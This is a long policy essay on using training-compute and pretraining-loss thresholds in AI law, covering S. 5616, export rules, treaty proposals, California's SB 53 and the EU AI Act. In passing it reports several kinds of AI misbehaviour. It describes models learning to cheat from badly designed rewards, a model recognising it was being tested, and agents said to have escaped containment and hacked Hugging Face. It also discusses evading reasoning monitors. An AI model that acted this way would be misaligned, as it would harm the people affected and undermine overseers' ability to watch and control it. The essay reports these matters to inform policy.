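A company that slows down for safety falls behind if its competitors don't. It can't tell from outside whether a competitor has kept a promise to "stop when our models become dangerous", but it might be able to tell whether the competitor has stayed below a certain amount of compute. Governments have the same problem. They are unlikely to let a rival's experts test their best models, but they might let those experts count their chips.

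Outsiders can detect large sites more easily than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that one program for finding data centres in satellite images identified every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100 chips) and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The table combines these figures with the earlier assumption that H100 chips run at half their peak speed.

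| Chips at one site | Can satellites identify it? | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Mostly, if nobody hides it | 2.3 days | 23 days | 234 days |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 23 days | 234 days | 6.4 years |
| 100 | No | 234 days | 6.4 years | 64 years |

A limit of 10^26 is therefore fairly easy to check, since exceeding it within a few months takes a conspicuous building. A limit of 10^24 is harder to check, because the owner of a single container could exceed it in under eight months. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, and a government might be able to hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Purchase records help, but roughly a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips may have no traceable owner.

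### S. 5616: a number for coverage, a judgement for the ban

In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill that tied federal oversight to a compute figure. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, would have covered a model that met three conditions:

- its training took more than 10^26 operations;
- it was general-purpose, or its developer had designed it to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities;
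- users in the United States could access it.

The bill had no test based on money and no procedure for showing that a covered model was harmless. The exception mentioned in its definition only required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years.

Developers who crossed the threshold took on several duties at once. The full text, reproduced in the legislative database AGORA, required them to follow federal standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity. Before releasing a model, they also had to run an evaluation designed by a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and send the office the results. The evaluation compared what a person could do with and without the model's help, and it could cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats.

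The bill fell slightly short of a licensing system, because nobody needed permission to train a model and the bill did not expressly make developers wait for approval before release. The office could open a review, which it had to finish within 90 days, and could prohibit the release if it found the developer had not reduced these risks enough. The developer could then ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

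The number alone thus decided who had to test and secure a model, but banning a model required a finding about the model itself. The bill's weaknesses were in other provisions. It defined "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer could have used an untested model internally indefinitely. Read literally, the condition about American users also excluded models still in training, although some of the standards concerned training. The sponsors are unlikely to have intended that. The bill lapsed, and AGORA lists it as defunct.

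### The export rule on model weights

A few weeks later the Commerce Department used the same number to control exports. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on January 15, 2025, required a licence to send certain model weights abroad. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the rule covered the unpublished weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The requirement applied to every destination, according to the National Law Review, and also to some weights produced in other countries.

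A number suits export controls because whether a model can be sent abroad has to be decided before export, and a company's shipping department can check a compute figure more easily than a model's ability to design weapons. The exporter can't take back a file once someone abroad has copied it.

The rule had large exemptions, though. The trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list three. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they exceeded 10^26 operations. Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could also export controlled weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

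ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the second carve-out as comparing models by training operations, not power. On that reading, the rule didn't control a model trained with less compute than the most advanced published model, so the threshold would rise as more advanced models were published. If a leading model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations were published, closed models below that figure would no longer be controlled. Exporters could classify their own models, using guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or technical opinions from other agencies, or ask BIS to decide. If the exemption compared power instead, it would have required some of the disputed evaluation that a number is supposed to avoid.

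A threshold that rises with the best open models makes sense for export controls, since there is little point in withholding a model when a rival can get a better one for free. It would work poorly in safety law, because closed models don't become safer when an equally capable, dangerous open model appears.

The control on weights was never really tested. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and the department did not enforce it. BIS submitted a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

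### One scheme, two numbers

The proposed international agreements mentioned at the start would go further by making some training illegal regardless of what the model could do. The four that give figures all date from 2025: Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button". The table shows the "regulated" and "strict" thresholds that *How to Catch a GPU* lists for them.

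| Proposal | Regulated: total operations | Strict: total operations | Regulated: operations per second | Strict: operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^25 (licence) | 10^27 | 10^18 | 10^20 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 (licence) | 10^27 | 10^17 | 10^19 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 (monitoring) | 10^24 | 16 H100 chips | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10^25 | None | None |

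Under Aguirre's scheme, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would apply for a licence, and somebody would examine the plan. A run of 2 × 10^27 operations would be illegal whatever the evidence, so nobody would examine it. The lower threshold works as a filter and the higher one as a ban. Scher and colleagues add a separate ban on more than 10^23 operations of post-training, which would stop developers from extensively improving an existing model.

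The limits on speed make the limits on totals easier to enforce. At 10^19 operations per second, the most that Miotti and colleagues would allow, a cluster needs more than three years to reach 10^27 operations. Inspectors could therefore count the chips at a site and worry less about each run's total. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations per second is less of an obstacle, since a cluster at that speed reaches the same total in 116 days.

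All three schemes that use both thresholds set the ban at 100 times the regulated level. That gap gives them some protection against better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, the rate used earlier, an ability that takes 10^27 operations today will take about 6 × 10^25 in three years. It will then fall below the ban but still need a licence. It will fall below the lower threshold about five years from now, or two and a half if algorithms improve twice as fast.

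Governments would have to lower both thresholds to keep up, and detection would then become a problem again. The regulated speeds in the table correspond to sites of between 16 and about 1,000 H100 chips, which satellites probably can't identify. *How to Catch a GPU* describes tracking new chips from the factory as more promising, because only a handful of firms can make them. Tracking new chips would not find any that were already hidden.

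### A limit on loss instead of compute

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing limits on pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss on a test text of N tokens is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity. A loss of 0.70 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%, and a loss of 0.90 means about 41%.

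Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's figures as a first step. In the central passage, quoted at length in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), he predicts "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

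That window may be close. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. An unreleased OpenAI model had a loss of 0.732 in November. If the trend continued, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four.

One clear advantage of loss over compute is that it reflects better algorithms and data as well as bigger runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers it to compute alone for this reason. But loss lacks some of what makes compute attractive as a deciding test, because a developer can only forecast it before training and an outsider can't infer it from a power bill or a count of chips.

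Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 180. Their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56, so a rule that stops models below 0.70 would stop only the second. An auditor could fix this by dividing total loss by the number of characters instead, but would also need to test all models on the same text.

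### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But he objected to basing a limit on it, mainly because loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they practise tasks and receive rewards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and a more detailed Chinese account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), report his figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

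| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different scales, so losses can be compared only within a company. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability, but that a model with a high loss may have that ability too. The problem looks larger in Mowshowitz's reading of the OpenAI data, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted nearly all the progress made between them.

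Kaplan also thinks developers could game a loss limit at almost no cost. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train partly for some other objective. Either change would worsen the measured loss without worsening the finished product, which is what customers pay for. A company could lower a score for overall capability only by selling a worse product or lying. Compute is also harder to game than loss.

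His last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, in which one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He compares four Claude models that went through post-training together. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the scores improved from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10, 2.79 and finally 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. The comparison also doesn't isolate the amount of reinforcement learning, so it supports his prediction only indirectly. Pachocki's side can point to a risk in the other direction, since models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

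Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. A limit on the capability score would still be numerical, but it would depend on tests of a finished model.

### Would an imperfect limit still help?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) two days before Kaplan. Larsen, Lifland and Westover looked at a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They think it would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down.

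They agree that companies could game a measure based on loss. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this, but might not be able to tell whether a switch to predicting several tokens at once was evasion or ordinary research. They also suspect that existing pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

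Larsen and colleagues worry most about what they call overhang. Under a cap, researchers would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the cap ended, or one company broke it, progress could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the cap. Someone could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too. They still support Pachocki's proposal as it stands, because a delay is useful in itself and companies could amend a standard once it existed. They assume a competent third party would judge compliance, though Pachocki doesn't name one.

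That reply works for a voluntary standard that a few companies can revise in a month. It is weaker for a statute such as California's, because companies would have plenty of time to exploit a bad definition before the legislature changed it.

### Evasion, harmless models and obsolescence

A developer can stop a training run just below any fixed threshold. By the scaling law used earlier for fine-tuning, a run that ends 10% short has a loss only about 1.6% higher, a difference researchers could hardly detect. This is a real failure if the threshold triggers safety duties, because a nearly identical model avoids all of them. But if the threshold is a ban, a developer who stops at 9 × 10^26 operations under a limit of 10^27 has complied with the limit as intended. The evasions that matter for a ban are hiding part of the computation and splitting a project so that no single run counts as too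 large.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) face this problem in defining which work a limit on AI research should cover. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. If it must err, they would rather it restrict harmless work than allow dangerous work.

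Acting on that preference means banning some harmless models. The translation model from an earlier example, with 2 × 10^26 operations, would be illegal under two of the four international proposals. Banning a model costs far more than making its developer write a report. Suppose that each ban on a harmless model costs society $1 billion in lost benefits. If a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage, the formula given earlier supports a ban only when more than 9% of the models above the line are dangerous. If it would do $1 trillion of damage, 0.1% is enough. The case for a conclusive ban therefore depends heavily on how bad one thinks the worst outcomes are. Lawmakers still have to settle that dispute when they choose the number, but it doesn't have to be reopened for each model.

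Over time, a threshold that triggers paperwork tends to become too low as ordinary models cross it, while a threshold for a ban tends to become too high because the same ability takes less compute each year. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less than 10^26 operations, so a ban at that level would not have covered them. Lowering the threshold would restore the ban's effect for a while, but it would also ban more harmless models and require inspectors who can find smaller sites.

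### Where a conclusive number is defensible

A compute threshold can safely be the only test when a wrong classification does little harm. Requiring registration is the obvious case. Requiring basic protection against theft is another, at least for companies that already spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run.

Letting a compute threshold decide by itself is also defensible when the aim is to delay an irreversible step, provided that someone reviews the model soon afterwards. A licence requirement for exporting weights works this way if officials decide promptly, and so would a short pause after a model crosses the threshold. The review needs a deadline, because without one the temporary hold becomes a ban that no one has justified.

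Rival companies or states may do better with a crude limit that both can check than with a subtle one that neither trusts. For compute, that favors a limit of about 10^26 operations or above, which a developer can't reach quickly without a large site, and an agreement that lasts a few years and requires the parties to renegotiate the figure. A loss limit could work among a few companies that let auditors in, but would be hard to enforce against a state that refused.

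The case for letting a number decide by itself is weakest when crossing the threshold triggers a permanent ban or expensive duties, and ordinary commercial models cross it. Such a threshold covers many harmless models, and even a decent review would be better at separating them from harmful ones. If no decent review exists yet, a legislature can let the number decide until an expiry date set in the law.

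## What happens when a capable model falls below the threshold?

An expiry date guards against a threshold that goes out of date slowly, but 10^26 operations may already have stopped identifying the leading models. If the threshold decides which models the law covers, the duties don't apply to a capable model below it. If the threshold is a first filter, the model is never flagged for review, so the quality of the review makes no difference. Critics used to illustrate this problem with small models that outperformed older, larger ones, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the problem also affects frontier models.

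### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4 Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, repeated this on X and added that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, 机器之心 reports. According to backslashN, McCandlish also clarified that the count includes post-training, so the models don't fall below the threshold just because Anthropic left out reinforcement learning.

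The disclosure didn't identify the models below 10^26 or give a figure for any of them, and "most" allows exceptions. Forum user Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took less. Anthropic's most capable models may therefore still be above the American threshold.

Nesov's guesses also show how hard the figure is to check from outside. He first assumed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and were trained on about 120 tokens per active parameter. By the usual formula, that makes 3.0 × 10^26 operations. He now suggests 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7.3 × 10^25 operations. The first estimate is about four times the second, and they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Knowing how many chips a developer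 used wouldn't be enough to determine the figure, because older chips perform about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit number format as in a 16-bit one, and an outsider may not know which format the developer chose.

Kaplan also thinks that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need huge amounts of it for experiments and synthetic data. But the link between a model's capability and the compute used in a single training run has weakened.

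Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because the disclosure supports the lower threshold it has called for since June 2026. But a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to advertise that some of its leading models fall outside American laws.

### What California could still require

Under SB 53, a company that has never started a training run above 10^26 operations has no duties, however capable its models or large its revenue. Once a company has trained one model above that threshold, it is a frontier developer, and the definition reproduced by Counsel Stack sets no end date for that status. But the status brings few duties by itself, because nearly all of them concern the developer's "frontier models".

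| Duty under SB 53 | What it concerns | Does it apply to a capable model below the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | The developer's frontier models | No |
| Public report at release | A new or substantially modified frontier model | No |
| Incident reports | Certain kinds of theft, harm or deception involving a frontier model | No |
| Summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | Internal use of the developer's frontier models | No |
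| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Risk from frontier models, and how the developer manages it | Probably not |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Only if the report also concerns a frontier model or a breach |

Suppose a rich company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and replaces it in 2026 with a better one that took 8 × 10^25. Under SB 53, the company remains a large frontier developer and must keep a framework for the old model as long as it has that model. It doesn't have to publish anything about the new model, or report an incident in which the new model escapes control and injures someone. Even a risk that the new model will kill thousands of people isn't a "catastrophic risk" under the law, because the definition covers only frontier models.

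The wording leaves some cases unclear, such as how to count the compute for a model built from an earlier one. The law adds the original training run to any later training that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". For example, a developer might train a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then add 10^25 of reinforcement learning for the first release. For the second release, the developer adds 1.5 × 10^25 of further pretraining and another 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The second release is a frontier model if it starts from the first release, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26, but not if it starts from the base model, for a total of 9.5 × 10^25.

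It is also unclear whether Anthropic adds up compute across releases in this way. Nesov thinks Anthropic is probably continuing to pretrain older models. If Anthropic counts only the training specific to each release, some of the models it places below 10^26 could exceed that threshold by California's method.

The law is also unclear about a training run that ends early. A developer that starts training and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations appears to become a frontier developer at once. If it stops at 9 × 10^25, it has no frontier model, because the law defines one by the compute actually used. It would then still be a frontier developer but have almost nothing to report. A lawyer could also argue that it was never a frontier developer, since the frontier model never existed.

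SB 53's definition also doesn't mention the compute used to produce training data or to train a larger model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. The strict reading excludes both. A court might count the compute a developer used to generate data specifically for one model, since generating that data was arguably part of training the model.

An incident involving a model above the compute threshold doesn't always have to be reported either. When OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The reason may be the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which requires an injury or death, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases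 catastrophic risk. Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't change that definition.

### How capability escapes the count

When officials drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 analysis by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. Total training compute was then a reasonable guide to capability. The analysis describes several ways this has changed.

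Some training after pretraining counts towards the compute total but improves a model far more per operation than pretraining does. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and used less than 10% of the original pretraining compute for the reasoning training. Using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed the score very little. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, while adding only a fifth of its base model's pretraining compute to the total that counts towards a threshold.

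Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, so much of the compute behind the student's abilities is counted in the teacher's total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Laws typically count only the compute used to train the student, although training the teacher and generating its outputs also contribute to the student's abilities.

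In a hypothetical case, training a teacher model with 1.5 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^26 operations. The teacher then processes 15 trillion tokens for a student model with 300 billion parameters, which takes 4.5 × 10^25 operations at two per parameter for each token. Training the student on those tokens takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations, about 8% of the total for all three steps.

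Counting all the compute would create other problems. If one teacher model trains ten student models, a law could count all of the teacher's compute toward each student, or only a tenth of it. A start-up that trains its model on the answers of another company's model can't know how much compute went into that model.

Synthetic data causes a similar gap. For Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU counts this compute, but Executive Order 14110 didn't. Developers also use models to filter data, build practice tasks, and grade answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that current totals leave out the compute used by the grading models.

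Other gains come after training. OpenAI's o3 performed much better with tools than without them, and Claude Code makes a language model better at programming by connecting it to files and programs. Letting a model reason longer over each answer can also improve its performance.

Lawmakers can partly keep up with better algorithms by lowering the threshold. Epoch AI says that periodic updates would be enough if better pretraining algorithms were the only change. Updates are probably not enough once the training methods themselves change, because a lower threshold would still count an operation of reasoning training the same as an operation of pretraining.

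Epoch AI nevertheless expected frontier capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. The December disclosure seems to contradict this for single training runs, but not for a company's total compute. This favours tests applied to companies, at least for deciding which ones to monitor.

### Lowering the number

Anthropic's remedy is a threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to that figure in October and again on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his two main objections, that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations he associates with leading models, and that the costs would fall hardest on small firms and independent developers because rich laboratories can absorb them.

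Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the first point. If a frontier model takes 7 × 10^25 operations, that is only seven times the proposed line of 10^25. Even Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0, 3 × 10^26, is 30 times the line, not 100. Other companies' models may need more compute than Anthropic's, but a threshold has to cover efficient developers too.

The strength of Sacks's point about costs depends on which duties the law imposes. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million in chip rental at the optimistic price used earlier. If the developer only has to publish a short report and disclose incidents, at a hypothetical cost of $100,000, compliance adds about 1.4% to that bill. If it also needs a framework and yearly audits, bringing the total to $3 million, compliance adds 43%.

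A size test would spare start-ups most of that. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's proposal as a threshold for large developers, which suggests that the company wants one. The contents of the draft bill that circulated in Congress are less clear. 24/7 Wall St. quotes Sacks as warning that the draft would "eventually" cover most of Silicon Valley, while EconoTimes doesn't mention a size test in its account of the dispute. If the draft has a revenue or spending test like those in the state laws, his objection is much weaker for young companies, though some would face the heavier duties as they grew.

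Lowering the threshold would also bring more models to a regulator's attention. About twice as many models will exceed 10^25 operations as 10^26 by the end of 2028, according to the projection cited earlier. Both counts may be too high, because such projections rely partly on outside estimates of compute, and the estimates for Claude were too high.

Lowering the threshold would help only temporarily. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, cutting the threshold tenfold offsets about two and a half years of progress. If algorithms improve twice as fast, it offsets 15 months.

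A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to train would fall below the 10^26 threshold in American law but above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the EU's presumption would still apply. If "considerably less" than 10^26 in the disclosure meant less than 10^25 for some models, the EU would need another way to cover them.

### Designating a model individually

The AI Act has one. Under Article 52, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk even if it took less than 10^25 operations. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

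- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmark results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use;
- its effect on the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
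- the number of registered end users.

Several of these criteria address the gaps described above. A distilled model may do well on benchmarks, and an agent may have powerful tools, whatever their compute totals. Officials can also check the number of business users without testing the model. But that number measures a model's reach more than its abilities, and a model that a company uses only internally has no business users.

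Officials still have to know about a model before they can designate it. The EU's lower threshold helps them find out. The Commission treats 10^23 training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Officials can therefore ask about models well below the 10^25 threshold. California has no such lower tier, and SB 53 gives no official the power to designate a model.

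In the earlier screening example, the high threshold flagged 15 models and missed 5 of the 10 dangerous ones. Suppose designation is added, and expert alerts lead to reviews of 20 more models, including 2 of the 5 missed. Reviewers recognise 90% of dangerous models, so designation would catch 1.8 more on average, at about 11 reviews per model caught. Switching to the low threshold instead would catch 3.6 more but take 45 extra reviews, or 12.5 per model caught. The two methods need a similar number of reviews per model caught, but designation catches half as many models. If the alerts include only one dangerous model, designation needs about 22 reviews per model caught.

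Most alerts will also come late, because experts can judge a model only after they have used it or read about it. Designation therefore offers little protection against theft during training or harm soon after release.

### Who can change the threshold, and how fast

| Mechanism | Who decides | Can it lower the figure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Yes |
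| Annual review under SB 53 | California's legislature, after a recommendation | Only by a new statute |
| Review under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Under Secretary for AI Security | No, only raise it |

Ordinary models can cross the compute threshold while some of the best ones stay below it, and no single number can solve both problems. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold and also add benchmarks and indicators, which could address changes in training methods as well as better algorithms. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by three more.

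California's first review is due by January 1, 2027, four weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and the two kinds of developer. When SB 53 was new, lawyers expected the review to keep the law narrow. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a response to "scope creep", since cheaper computing would push more models over the threshold.

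The review's criteria favour simple tests. The text in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the department to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, how complex that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A capability test makes it hard for developers to know in advance. A training compute test makes it easy, but the fourfold gap between Nesov's guesses suggests that compute is harder for outsiders to verify than legislators may have hoped.

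The vetoed SB 1047 would have made updating easier. According to the California Legislature, it required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Under SB 53, the legislature instead receives a report by that date and has to pass a statute to make any change. If it did so in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for today's abilities halves every nine months, it would by then have fallen by almost two thirds, so legislators would have to set the threshold well below the level that suits current models.

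The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation. Yet according to the California State Assembly, legislators responded to opponents late in drafting by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. The finding also doesn't mention the case in Anthropic's disclosure, where a rich company's models are at the frontier but below the threshold.

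The FRONTIER Act's rulemaking would not help when a capable model falls below the threshold, because its sponsors apparently expected the threshold to cover too many companies over time, not too few.

### Adding another way to qualify

A law can also cover some models no matter how few operations their training took. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. It would have covered the 300-billion-parameter student in the earlier example if its developer had spent that much, even though its own training took only 2.7 × 10^25 operations.

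But the clause applied only if the teacher was a frontier model, meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. If a leading model took 8 × 10^25 operations, neither it nor its student would have been covered. The clause also did not address models that improve through reinforcement learning or better algorithms.

Adding a capability test to a compute threshold can widen or narrow a law's coverage, depending on whether legislators join the two with "or" or "and". A law that covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* with a high benchmark score includes capable models trained with less compute. If the law requires both, it still leaves those models out and also excludes models above the threshold that score low.

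Even a good capability test needs a cutoff, and some models will fall just below it. On the combined capability index that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article, Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 and Fable 5.1 scores 174.6. A cutoff of 170 would cover Fable 5.1 but miss Fable 5 by a tenth of a point. A fixed cutoff would also soon cover ordinary models. Anthropic's best released model scores 179.4, and an internal model from November already scores 186.3. A relative cutoff, such as "within ten points of the best released model", rises as the best released model improves, but a developer can't know before training what the cutoff will be when training ends.

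Two proposals in California combine capability with the size of the company. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed initiative, lists 10^26 operations as one of six measures of scale, along with valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue and staff. It also has a separate capability requirement and would let a commission adjust the compute figure. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a similar structure in its analysis of a proposed measure, under which a commission would define the capability threshold. If any of the size measures is enough, such a law could cover a rich company even if none of its models exceeds 10^26 operations, but might not cover a poorer company with a dangerous model.

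According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state report in November recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If "all" is meant literally, using little compute would not exempt a model. The state would then need another way to decide which models to test most thoroughly, or it would have to test thousands of harmless ones.

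### Which repair suits which use

| Repair | If compute is a first filter | If compute is the deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Lower number | Suitable, if reviews are cheap and the regulator can do enough of them | Suitable for light duties; heavy ones need a size test |
| Designation | Suitable, because officials already judge individual models | A backstop for rare cases |
| Frequent updates | Suitable, even at short notice | Necessary, but developers need notice before training |
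| Distillation clause | Useful for flagging students of powerful models | Suitable, because developers know what they distilled |
| Capability test | Suitable, with cheap benchmarks that select models for thorough tests | Risky, because developers learn their status late and can lower their scores |

The main difference between a filter and a deciding test is what happens to models covered by mistake when a regulator revises the rule to catch those it missed. Under a filter, their developers only undergo a review, so the regulator can lower the threshold or use a rough benchmark without doing much harm. Under a deciding test, the developers take on the full duties, and any that planned around the old rule have a fair complaint. A new threshold should therefore apply only to training runs that start after a certain date, except in an emergency.

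Designation, in which officials add individual models below the threshold, is least suited to a law that uses the threshold as the deciding test. If officials often add models, developers can no longer rely on the number, and the law loses the main advantage of a fixed rule. If they almost never do, capable models trained with less compute escape regulation. The EU can use designation more freely because its threshold only creates a presumption and its legal test is based on capability.

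Legislators could also amend SB 53 to keep 10^26 as the test for which companies are frontier developers, but apply the duties to each such company's most capable models, whatever their compute. This would answer Sacks's concern because no new company would come under the law, and it would stop a rich developer from replacing a regulated model with a better, unregulated one. The law still wouldn't cover a company that never exceeds 10^26. If Kaplan is right that such a company could stay at the frontier, California would also have to select companies by a lower compute threshold or by what they spend on AI.

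## Who judges a flagged model, and are they able to?

Lowering a threshold or designating individual models sends more models to a reviewer, which helps only if the reviewer can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. The screening example used invented figures, in which the reviewer recognised 90% of the dangerous models and cleared 95% of the harmless ones. Nobody has measured how accurate a real regulator would be.

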